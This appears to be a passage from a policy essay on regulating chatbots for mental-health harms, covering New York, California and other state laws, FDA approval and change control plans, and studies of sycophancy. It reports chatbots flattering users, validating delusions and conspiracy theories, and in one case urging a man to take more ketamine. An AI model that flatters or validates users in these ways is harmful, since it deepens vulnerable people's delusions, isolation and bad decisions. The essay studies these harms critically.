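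### Forbidden behaviour

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that regulates how chatbots converse with minors. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to users under 18 from 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship with the user, offer personal opinions or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It may not encourage secrecy or isolation, promote suicide or disordered eating, or produce sexually explicit material. The list also includes "flattery or sycophancy", which developers have been trying to train out of their models.

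The law affects adults too, because an operator may provide these features only after checking a user's age. Unless the attorney general's rules on age checks apply, the operator can't simply take a user's word that she is an adult, though it can take her word that she is a minor. It must offer more than one way to check, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. If an adult refuses every method, the operator must give her the restricted version.

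One item on the list could make chatbots less safe. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or wellbeing that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Hochul presents this as a way to stop chatbots from keeping sensitive information about minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). But read literally, it would also stop ChatGPT from using its safety summaries, so a 16-year-old's hint at suicide in one chat could not make ChatGPT more careful in the next. The list contains no exception for safety. The attorney general can issue regulations on how to apply the law, which might resolve the conflict.

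Other items are vague. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) also quotes Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who called the measure the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. The vagueness matters more because penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't define a violation. If each flattering reply counted as one, forty in an evening could cost an operator $1 million.

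Oregon and Washington will restrict some of the same behaviour with minors from the same date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Oregon forbids outputs that "simulate emotional dependence". Washington restricts excessive praise, statements that discourage breaks, and encouragement to withhold information from "trusted adults". Washington's law does not define the term, so the rule will be hard to apply when a child's family is abusive.

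### Audits and lawsuits

A risk assessment requires a developer to look for possible harms and record what it did about them, and an audit has an outsider check that work. Newsom signed a California law in September 2026 that requires both for risks to children. Legislators had removed a third-party audit from an earlier bill, SB 243, before passing it. Of the instruments short of approval, audits do the most to let someone outside the company check a developer's claims before anyone is hurt.

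Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and legal fees. The law also preserves claims under other laws, so a developer can't escape an ordinary lawsuit by showing that it followed SB 243. Oregon allows similar claims, and Washington allows private lawsuits through its Consumer Protection Act.

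Most chatbot bills proposed in 2026 instead leave enforcement to the state attorney general. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that business groups have long argued private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims, while Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, points out that an attorney general may lack the staff or money to enforce the law. A family can sue over a single death, but an office with few lawyers will probably wait for a pattern of complaints.

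### What the twelve companion laws share

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to start in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to maintain a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Ten also include protections for minors. The exceptions were Rhode Island and New York, but New York's October law then added the longest list of prohibitions.

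Even the common duties vary. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No fixed interval | Every three hours |

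Protocols in Connecticut and Rhode Island must also cover threats to other people, and those in Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, when someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number, but does not specify the intervention. A failed Virginia bill would have required operators to try to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases, which raised concerns about privacy and users' safety.

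States also differ on how hard an operator must look for minors. California's duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. Oregon's also apply when the operator has reason to believe so, and Colorado requires commercially reasonable methods of estimating age. Jaisimha calls narrow knowledge standards a "technical loophole", because a company can suspect that a user is 14 and do nothing. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objects that a company can't verify a user's age without invading privacy.

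### An adult who talks to ChatGPT every night

Most of these laws focus on companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship, and it is often unclear whether the laws also cover general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a 60-year-old widower talks to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for an hour every night and has stopped returning his sister's calls. ChatGPT remembers his wife's name, consoles him and agrees with most of what he says.

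California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. It must give human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. ChatGPT appears to qualify because it is already meeting this man's social needs. The exemption for productivity and customer service covers only bots that people use only for those purposes. CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example of a covered product when Newsom signed the law, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots.

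New York's first law depends on what the chatbot does. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three. If ChatGPT consoles the widower only when he raises his grief, it may not meet the second condition, and if he switches off its memory, it may not meet the first. OpenAI could also claim an exemption for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. California's law could therefore cover a conversation that New York's does not.

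The California Broadband & Video Association called California's definition too broad and asked for New York's instead, according to a California State Assembly analysis of a later bill. That bill would have a human moderator review a credible crisis before the chatbot could reply again.

Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". ChatGPT should be covered there from 2027 unless an exception applies. In March 2026, Transformer found that five of six similar state bills exempted chatbots housed within another service. Legislators could still amend those bills, but under such an exemption the widower could lose his protection by moving from ChatGPT to a chatbot inside a social network.

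New York's October law is the clearest. It covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", and exempts a research or productivity tool only if it can't respond on other topics, so it includes ChatGPT. But the law permits ChatGPT to flatter the widower once he has proved his age. If he refuses, he should get a version that may not flatter him or bring up the grief he described the night before.

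Even if the laws covered ChatGPT, they would do very little for him. Under the earlier laws, he might see a notice that ChatGPT is not human, which he already knows, and a crisis line if he mentions suicide. A reminder due after three hours would not appear in a one-hour conversation. The rules on emotional dependence mostly protect minors, although MultiState notes that some states apply their restrictions to everyone to avoid checking ages. None of the common duties requires OpenAI to notice that he no longer speaks to his sister. For adults like him and Torres, the larger gap is in what the laws require rather than in which chatbots they cover.

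### Congress and the states

Congress could replace these rules with national ones, but the Associated Press reported at the end of October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would require disclosures and ban AI companions for minors. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act and the SAFE Bots Act, part of a larger package called the KIDS Act, were also before Congress in spring 2026. Stanford HAI found in July that pending federal legislation focused narrowly on minors, so it would do little for the widower either.

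A federal statute can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and it asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them but leave protections for children in place.

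An executive order lacks the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress, as Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains, but it does create legal uncertainty. States kept legislating, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. Because the order would exempt child-safety laws, it gives legislators another reason to focus their bills on minors and leaves protections for adults more vulnerable.

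Courts could also strike down parts of these laws for restricting speech. The laws in California, Washington and New York, but not Oregon, have severability clauses, which keep the rest of a law in force if a court invalidates one part.

### Outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that seriously harm people by manipulating them or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It is less clear whether the ban covers flattery that a developer trained into a chatbot by accident. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. It applies to products put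 on the market after 9 December 2026.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was poorly suited to private conversations with chatbots, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. In February 2026, the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Much of what ChatGPT told Torres would probably be lawful, so those duties might not have helped him. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require age checks on companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material, but these checks do little to protect adults.

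China's internet regulator addressed emotional reliance much more directly in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft required providers of human-like chatbots to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene when they found extreme distress or addiction. Providers would also have to issue a reminder after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Such rules would make the widower's evenings a provider's concern, but only by requiring it to monitor his state of mind.

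### When each instrument acts

New York's first AI companion law took effect more than nine months after it was proposed, and the state's law taking effect in October 2026 will have taken eleven. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in about five weeks in 2025. But the legislative delay occurs only once, since the law then applies to every later model, whereas premarket approval can repeat part of the delay whenever the product changes.

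| Instrument | Example | When it acts | What triggers it | Must it be redone for each model version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | FDA review of medical devices | Before sale | A plan to sell a regulated product | Often, if the change is significant |
| Ban on a use | Illinois and Nevada on AI therapy | Once the law is in force | Offering or using AI for the forbidden purpose | No |
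| Disclosure and crisis protocol | New York's first companion law; California's SB 243 | During conversations | The start of a chat, time elapsed, or signs of suicidal thoughts | No, but the protocol must still work with the new model |
| Prohibited behaviour | New York's October 2026 law | During conversations | A forbidden output to a minor or to a user of unchecked age | No new permission, but any version can break the rule, so developers need to retest |
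| Risk assessment and audit | California's September 2026 law | Before harm, at times the law sets | A duty in the statute | Depends on which changes the statute covers |
| Liability | Private lawsuits under SB 243 | After harm | An injury and a legal claim | No |

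## The argument that approval cannot keep up

Of the legal instruments in use, only premarket approval may have to start again whenever a chatbot changes. Alison Darcy's complaint that AI moves faster than the FDA is mainly a complaint about this, and some lawyers who follow the agency share it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android*, a law firm's bulletin on AI tools for mental health, describes a federal government grappling with regulatory frameworks that "cannot keep pace" with AI. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

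1. Approval examines a fixed version of a product.
2. Reviewing a version takes longer than the interval between versions.
3. New versions change behaviour that matters for safety.
4. Approval can attach only to a version.
5. So approval either freezes the product or certifies versions that are already obsolete.

The argument depends on premise 4 more than it seems to. Regulators usually examine fixed versions, but the conclusion follows only if they have no alternative.

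### An older worry about law and technology

Legal scholars called this "the pacing problem" long before ChatGPT. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection he co-edited, the law professor Gary Marchant traced the problem to two causes: many legal frameworks assume that technology stands still, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them are becoming slower to adapt. A slow agency can hire more reviewers, but rules written for products that never change have to be rewritten.

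David Collingridge had described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse, so that people can correct mistakes cheaply.

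By that standard a chatbot looks fairly manageable. Once OpenAI had decided to restore the older GPT-4o in April 2025, it needed only about a day. Users' attachment is harder to reverse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Easy correction also helps only if somebody notices the harm, which can take a long time when conversations are private.

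### GPT-5 on the FDA's calendar

Suppose the law had required FDA permission for ChatGPT, and OpenAI had applied on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. The review time would depend on the route. Most moderate-risk devices go through a 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which creates a category that later products can use for comparison. The FDA has agreed with industry on review goals of 90 days for a 510(k) and 150 for a De Novo request, excluding time the maker spends answering questions. The goals also exclude the time a maker spends gathering evidence, which accounts for much of the gap between them and the seven years that Brookings gives for devices.

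Two recent cases indicate how long the FDA takes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, reports that the agency cleared a language-model device from the company UpDoc on 23 December 2025, under the number K253281. The first two digits are the year of filing, so the review took less than a year, and the high serial number suggests it took less than six months. But UpDoc's device is much narrower than ChatGPT, because the model only handles the conversation with the patient and a fixed protocol determines the treatment.

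The other case is TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected companies offer digital health devices before authorisation. The FDA began taking applications on 2 January 2026 and, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), announced the first participant on 22 July. It took 201 days to admit anyone, even though the pilot was designed to avoid waiting for a full review.

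Setting these periods against OpenAI's releases gives the following calendar.

| Date | What OpenAI did | A review begun on 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 | Day 0 |
| 3 October 2025 | Updated GPT-5 for conversations with people in distress | Day 57 |
| 5 November 2025 | – | Day 90, the goal for a 510(k) |
| 12 November 2025 | Launched GPT-5.1 | Day 97 |
| 11 December 2025 | Launched GPT-5.2 | Day 126 |
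| 4 January 2026 | – | Day 150, the goal for a De Novo request |
| 24 February 2026 | – | Day 201, the time TEMPO took to admit its first company |
| May 2026 | Announced safety summaries | About nine months |
| November 2026 | Offered GPT-6.2 Astra | About fifteen months |

The table omits many smaller updates and some models, but it is enough to support the second premise. Even if the FDA had met its shortest review goal, it would have cleared the August version of GPT-5 on 5 November, 33 days after OpenAI replaced it. By the time Epoch AI, a research group, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* in November 2026, OpenAI had moved on to another generation of models.

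If R is the length of a review and T the average interval between versions, an approved chatbot trails the newest one by roughly

lag = R / T

versions. The four releases and updates of 2025 in the table came 42 days apart on average. A 90-day review would therefore leave users about two versions behind, a 150-day review between three and four, and a 201-day wait almost five.

If OpenAI filed each version as soon as it was ready and the FDA reviewed several at once, users would still receive a new version about every six weeks, though each would arrive 90 days late. The product would freeze only if the agency handled one version at a time or the maker could not afford to keep filing.

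Even a steady delay has a drawback, because it holds back repairs too. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 handled difficult conversations about mental health far better after its October update. A 90-day review would have delayed that repair until 1 January 2026. But a similar review of the flattering update of April 2025 might have stopped its release, if the reviewers had taken seriously what some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed. Delay protects users only when the new version is worse than the old one, and nobody knows whether it is without testing it.

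Those two updates also support the third premise, that new versions change behaviour that matters for safety. An independent test supports it too, finding that the behaviour of one model endpoint (an address through which software calls a model) reversed within two months. But the premise also weakens the case for having no review at all, because if behaviour can change this much, a good record for the last version is weak evidence of how the next one will behave.

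### Woebot's choice

Woebot should have been one of the easier chatbots to regulate, because its software chose among replies that writers had composed in advance. It could not have told Eugene Torres to take more ketamine unless a writer had scripted that reply. Darcy, a psychologist, launched Woebot in 2017 to teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's programme for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review.

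The company closed the app on 30 June 2025, still without FDA authorisation. Darcy attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of obtaining it. Meanwhile, large language models had made scripted conversation look dated, and the FDA had not authorised any therapy device built on them. Nicholas Jacobson, whose group at Dartmouth developed its own therapy chatbot, has argued that firms in this position must choose between getting approval and staying relevant. A company that keeps the version it tested falls behind its competitors, but if it switches to a better model, its clinical evidence no longer applies to the product it sells.

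The case is better evidence that approval is costly than that it is too slow. Woebot's scripts changed slowly enough for the FDA to have finished examining them. Having to prove that its product worked hurt the company because it was competing with general-purpose chatbots that did not have to. Darcy's explanation is also a founder's account of a business failure, which may have had other causes, such as too few paying customers. Still, the outcome was perverse in terms of safety, because the chatbot that could only give replies written by people disappeared while the one that had encouraged Torres remained on sale.

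### Approving a plan instead of a version

US law allows approval to cover later versions of a product, so the claim that approval can attach only to a single version is false. A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes in advance how it will change its product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release later versions that follow it without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), a status tracker published by an app company.

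In a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

The plan for a therapy app for adults with mild depression, for example, might allow the maker to retrain the model every two months so that it agrees less often with users' false beliefs. Before each release, the maker would run the new version through 300 test conversations, which clinicians would grade. The new version could go out only if it never affirmed a delusion and missed no more signs of crisis than the old one. The plan would also have to consider whether a more argumentative chatbot might drive users away, and say how the maker would detect this. If the maker later wanted the app to treat bipolar disorder, it would have to submit a new application, because the device's purpose would change.

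The number of conversations matters. If a model really fails in a proportion p of conversations like those in the test, the probability that it passes n of them without a single failure is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

If the chatbot failed in 1% of conversations, a test of 300 would have about a 5% chance of finding no failures. Such a result would give the FDA reasonable confidence that the failure rate was below 1%. To show that it was below 0.1%, the maker would need about 3,000 conversations. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the hard part of testing generative AI. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, which is hard to ensure when a delusion develops over weeks.

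Innolitics' author told an FDA committee in 2024 that such a plan was like software testing in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved". The plan's main weakness is that it can be no better than those tests. Before October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests left out emotional reliance, so a plan based on them would have passed a version that made users more attached to the chatbot. The regulator would need a way to add tests when new harms were found.

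Many therapy apps also run on a model that belongs to another company. If OpenAI or Anthropic updates that model, the app can change without its maker doing anything. Innolitics recommends negotiating contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes, and its author once proposed rerunning the tests every night to catch unannounced changes. In August 2026 the FDA suggested a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would confidentially give the agency information about its training, safeguards and known failures. App makers could cite the file in their applications with the developer's permission. But the FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

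A plan also works only for changes the maker can foresee. It suits regular retraining, and perhaps repairs like OpenAI's October update. A move from GPT-5 to GPT-6 would be much harder to describe in advance. The premise is therefore true only in the weaker sense that approval struggles with changes nobody anticipated.

### A review that ChatGPT does not face

The FDA does not review ChatGPT, so the complaint that its review is too slow for the chatbot is misplaced. American law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), from a November 2025 advisory meeting on mental health devices, covered products "intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". OpenAI sells ChatGPT for general use, so the chatbot usually falls outside the definition even when someone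 regularly uses it as a therapist.

Makers of wellness apps have another way to avoid review. The FDA's general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, covers low-risk products that claim to help with things like managing stress. According to Moen, a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder disqualifies a product. Two apps could therefore give a user the same reply, but only the one advertised as a treatment would need authorisation. This gives a cautious company a reason to say less about its product's purpose. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that no company wants to be the test case.

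The FDA has reviewed little in this area, according to its own records. Its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026. Moen checked them later that month and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The list is incomplete, since the FDA compiles it mainly by searching authorisation documents for AI-related terms. But Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, told the advisory committee in November 2025 that the FDA had authorised no such product.

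Officials are less clear about generative AI in other fields of medicine. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses it, but Innolitics counts UpDoc's device as an authorised device that does. They may disagree about whether a device counts as generative when fixed rules make its medical decisions.

The mental health software that the FDA has authorised is different from chatbots. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) describes a prescription smartphone app that treats negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, in adults with schizophrenia, alongside care from a clinician. The app went through the 510(k) process with results from a phase 3 trial, but it is not a conversational AI.

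Congress could widen the definition of a medical device to include general-purpose chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers advertise them for health. If that oversight required premarket approval, slow reviews would become a problem for ChatGPT. At present, the larger problem is that the FDA does not review ChatGPT at all, which faster reviews would not change.

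### What the FDA has done

The November 2025 meeting was the FDA's main public discussion of generative AI for mental health, but it did not focus on the products most people use. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that broadly available generative AI tools would not be the focus, according to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Some speakers raised them anyway. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a survey in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models said they had used one for mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

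On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all types of medical devices. Its announcement quoted Tarver as saying that patients and clinicians deserve an approach that "keeps pace" with innovation (FDA, 2026). The paper commits the agency to very little. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces it, says that the paper is not even draft guidance and does not consider whether the agency would need new legal powers.

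Its proposals would still address parts of the argument about speed. The FDA would rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy would rank low, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. The agency would also judge a conversation as a whole, because a chat that begins with information can drift into telling the user what to do. Torres's conversations drifted this way, from an abstract theory to instructions about his medication.

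Testing would resemble the way medicine assesses doctors. Testers would first give a device standardised tests, some of which directly concern harmful validation. They would check how quickly it recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, whether it reassures people too readily and how it responds to emotional manipulation. Refusing too often would count as a failure. The maker might then run the device silently alongside real care, have clinicians judge its answers, or conduct a clinical study. The FDA would test the finished product that patients use, not just the underlying model.

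The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on the market if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards, which is the proposal that matters most for speed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists methods under consideration, including repeating the original tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of real conversations. Such monitoring would weaken the premise that approval examines only a fixed version, because part of the examination would continue as the product changed. Innolitics, which earns its income from companies that would save money this way, favours the exchange and calls a study done before sale a snapshot of "one model version, one test population". Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such exchanges before and, in her experience, has been reluctant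 to make them.

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating devices by independence and possible harm, but does not want the ratings to become a new classification system by default. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would rate the same device alike. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would lead makers to design around them instead of the actual risks.

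Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, praised the paper and said that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors and reactionary responses to them.

None of this will produce rules soon, which is a clear example of the pacing problem. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but the main guidance only years later. The agency's list for the current fiscal year includes guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments, but only as "under construction". However, the FDA may not need to wait for formal rules, since it began authorising change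 control plans case by case long before its guidance on them was final.

TEMPO is the closest the agency has come to letting generative AI treat mental illness. By September 2026 it had admitted four companies, two of them in behavioural health. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes how one of them, Limbic, will treat Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. A voice agent conducts 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions, receives real-time safety alerts and can take over. Limbic applied with more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

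The FDA agrees not to enforce certain rules for companies in the pilot. These can include the requirement for authorisation before sale. In return, the companies collect data on how patients fare. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* says the agency expects them to use those data to apply for authorisation eventually. The arrangement tests whether evidence gathered during use can replace some of the evidence otherwise required before sale. But the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for their intended uses. The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* adds that the agency has not specified what would happen to patients if the data proved inconclusive.

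The pilot will also provide little evidence about the people at the centre of the chatbot debate. It excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients and is meant to admit only about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. MedTech Dive reports that the app from SonderMind, the other behavioural health participant, is unsuitable for people with suicidal thoughts, manic episodes or psychosis. Alexander Taylor's diagnoses would have excluded him, but no similar restriction kept him from using ChatGPT.

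### Who sets the pace

Developers decide when to release a model, but the argument assumes that the interval between versions is fixed and that regulators must adapt to it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No regulator had ordered either step. Six weeks is also the average interval between the OpenAI releases and updates of 2025 in the table.

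Anthropic's delays had nothing to do with users in distress, and they do not show that a developer would wait 90 days before every release. A company that waits alone may also lose customers to competitors that don't. A legal waiting period would remove that disadvantage by applying to every company. The law could let developers release narrow safety fixes at once under a change control plan and reserve full review for new models. Regulators would then have to check what companies call a fix, since a company in a hurry would be tempted to describe a new model as one.

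The argument from speed does not apply to prohibitions or liability, which cover every version without a review. A court can judge a harmful reply years later, even if the developer has since replaced the model. Frequent releases do make such a case harder to prove. Torres could show a court his own transcript, but he would need OpenAI's records, and probably a preserved copy of the model, to find out how often the same version gave other users similar answers.

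## The argument that developers need outside pressure

Prohibitions and liability avoid the delays of premarket review, but nobody would need them if developers already had enough reason to make their chatbots safe. Dignum and colleagues think that developers do not. Filled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Much of the harm falls on people other than the developer.
2. Agreeable behaviour raises use and ratings.
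3. Competition punishes a developer that is cautious alone.
4. Law can change these payoffs.
5. Law can do so without making things worse.
6. So developers need pressure from outside.

Even well-meaning managers at a chatbot company could end up with a chatbot that agrees too much if they judge each new version by how many people come back to it.

### Who bears the cost

When a factory pollutes a river, people downstream pay for the damage instead of the factory. Economists call such a cost an externality. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports of mental harm linked to chatbots, gathered through a web form by a support group called the Human Line Project. Relatives, partners, friends and others close to the user wrote 90 of them. More than half of the reports mentioned social isolation, a third the breakdown of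 a relationship and a sixth the loss of a job. Four described a suicide. Everyone who filled in the form had come to report harm, and nobody verified the accounts, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. But when a chatbot does cause harm, most of it falls on the user and their family, not the developer.

Chatbot users are usually also customers, and customers normally leave when a product harms them. Delusions weaken this check on developers. About 40% of the reports described a loss of insight, meaning the person could no longer tell that something was wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations led by an Anthropic researcher, describes about 50 instances in which users came to hold distorted beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result,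 and most kept those beliefs, so a developer that tracked only cancellations would miss these cases.

The premise is only that much of the harm falls on people other than developers, which is hard to deny. Developers do face some consequences. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

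### What people like to hear

Whether users prefer an agreeable chatbot is more open to dispute. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the posters in 51% of cases, although readers had judged every one of them to be in the wrong.

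Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effects of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the forum's disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the approving version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends, by about half a point. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

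In the live conversations, participants still rated the approving chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

In the live experiment, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 13% therefore measures how much people prefer approval to condemnation, and it may overstate what a developer would lose by making a flattering chatbot honest rather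 than harsh. It also measures what people intended after one exchange, which may differ from what they would do.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied the effect of making an ordinary chatbot more flattering. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the sycophantic one.

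Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this difference could be due to chance. They preferred a newer model, GPT-5.2, to GPT-4o by a wider margin, so developers can evidently please users without flattering them more.

The two studies are compatible if people like a chatbot more as it moves from condemning them to supporting them, but only up to about the level of agreement they already get. A developer would then gain nothing by adding flattery but might lose users by removing a lot of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of the market is consistent with this. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. The second premise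 is therefore true in a modest form. Users' tastes don't push developers to make chatbots more sycophantic than they are today, or less.

That level may do little damage to many decisions. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 experts had predicted that it would drive them apart. The flattery came with useful information, and participants seem to have discounted it. But dividing money between investments is very different from deciding whether the world is a simulation, and the experiment doesn't show whether Eugene Torres would have discounted the flattery too.

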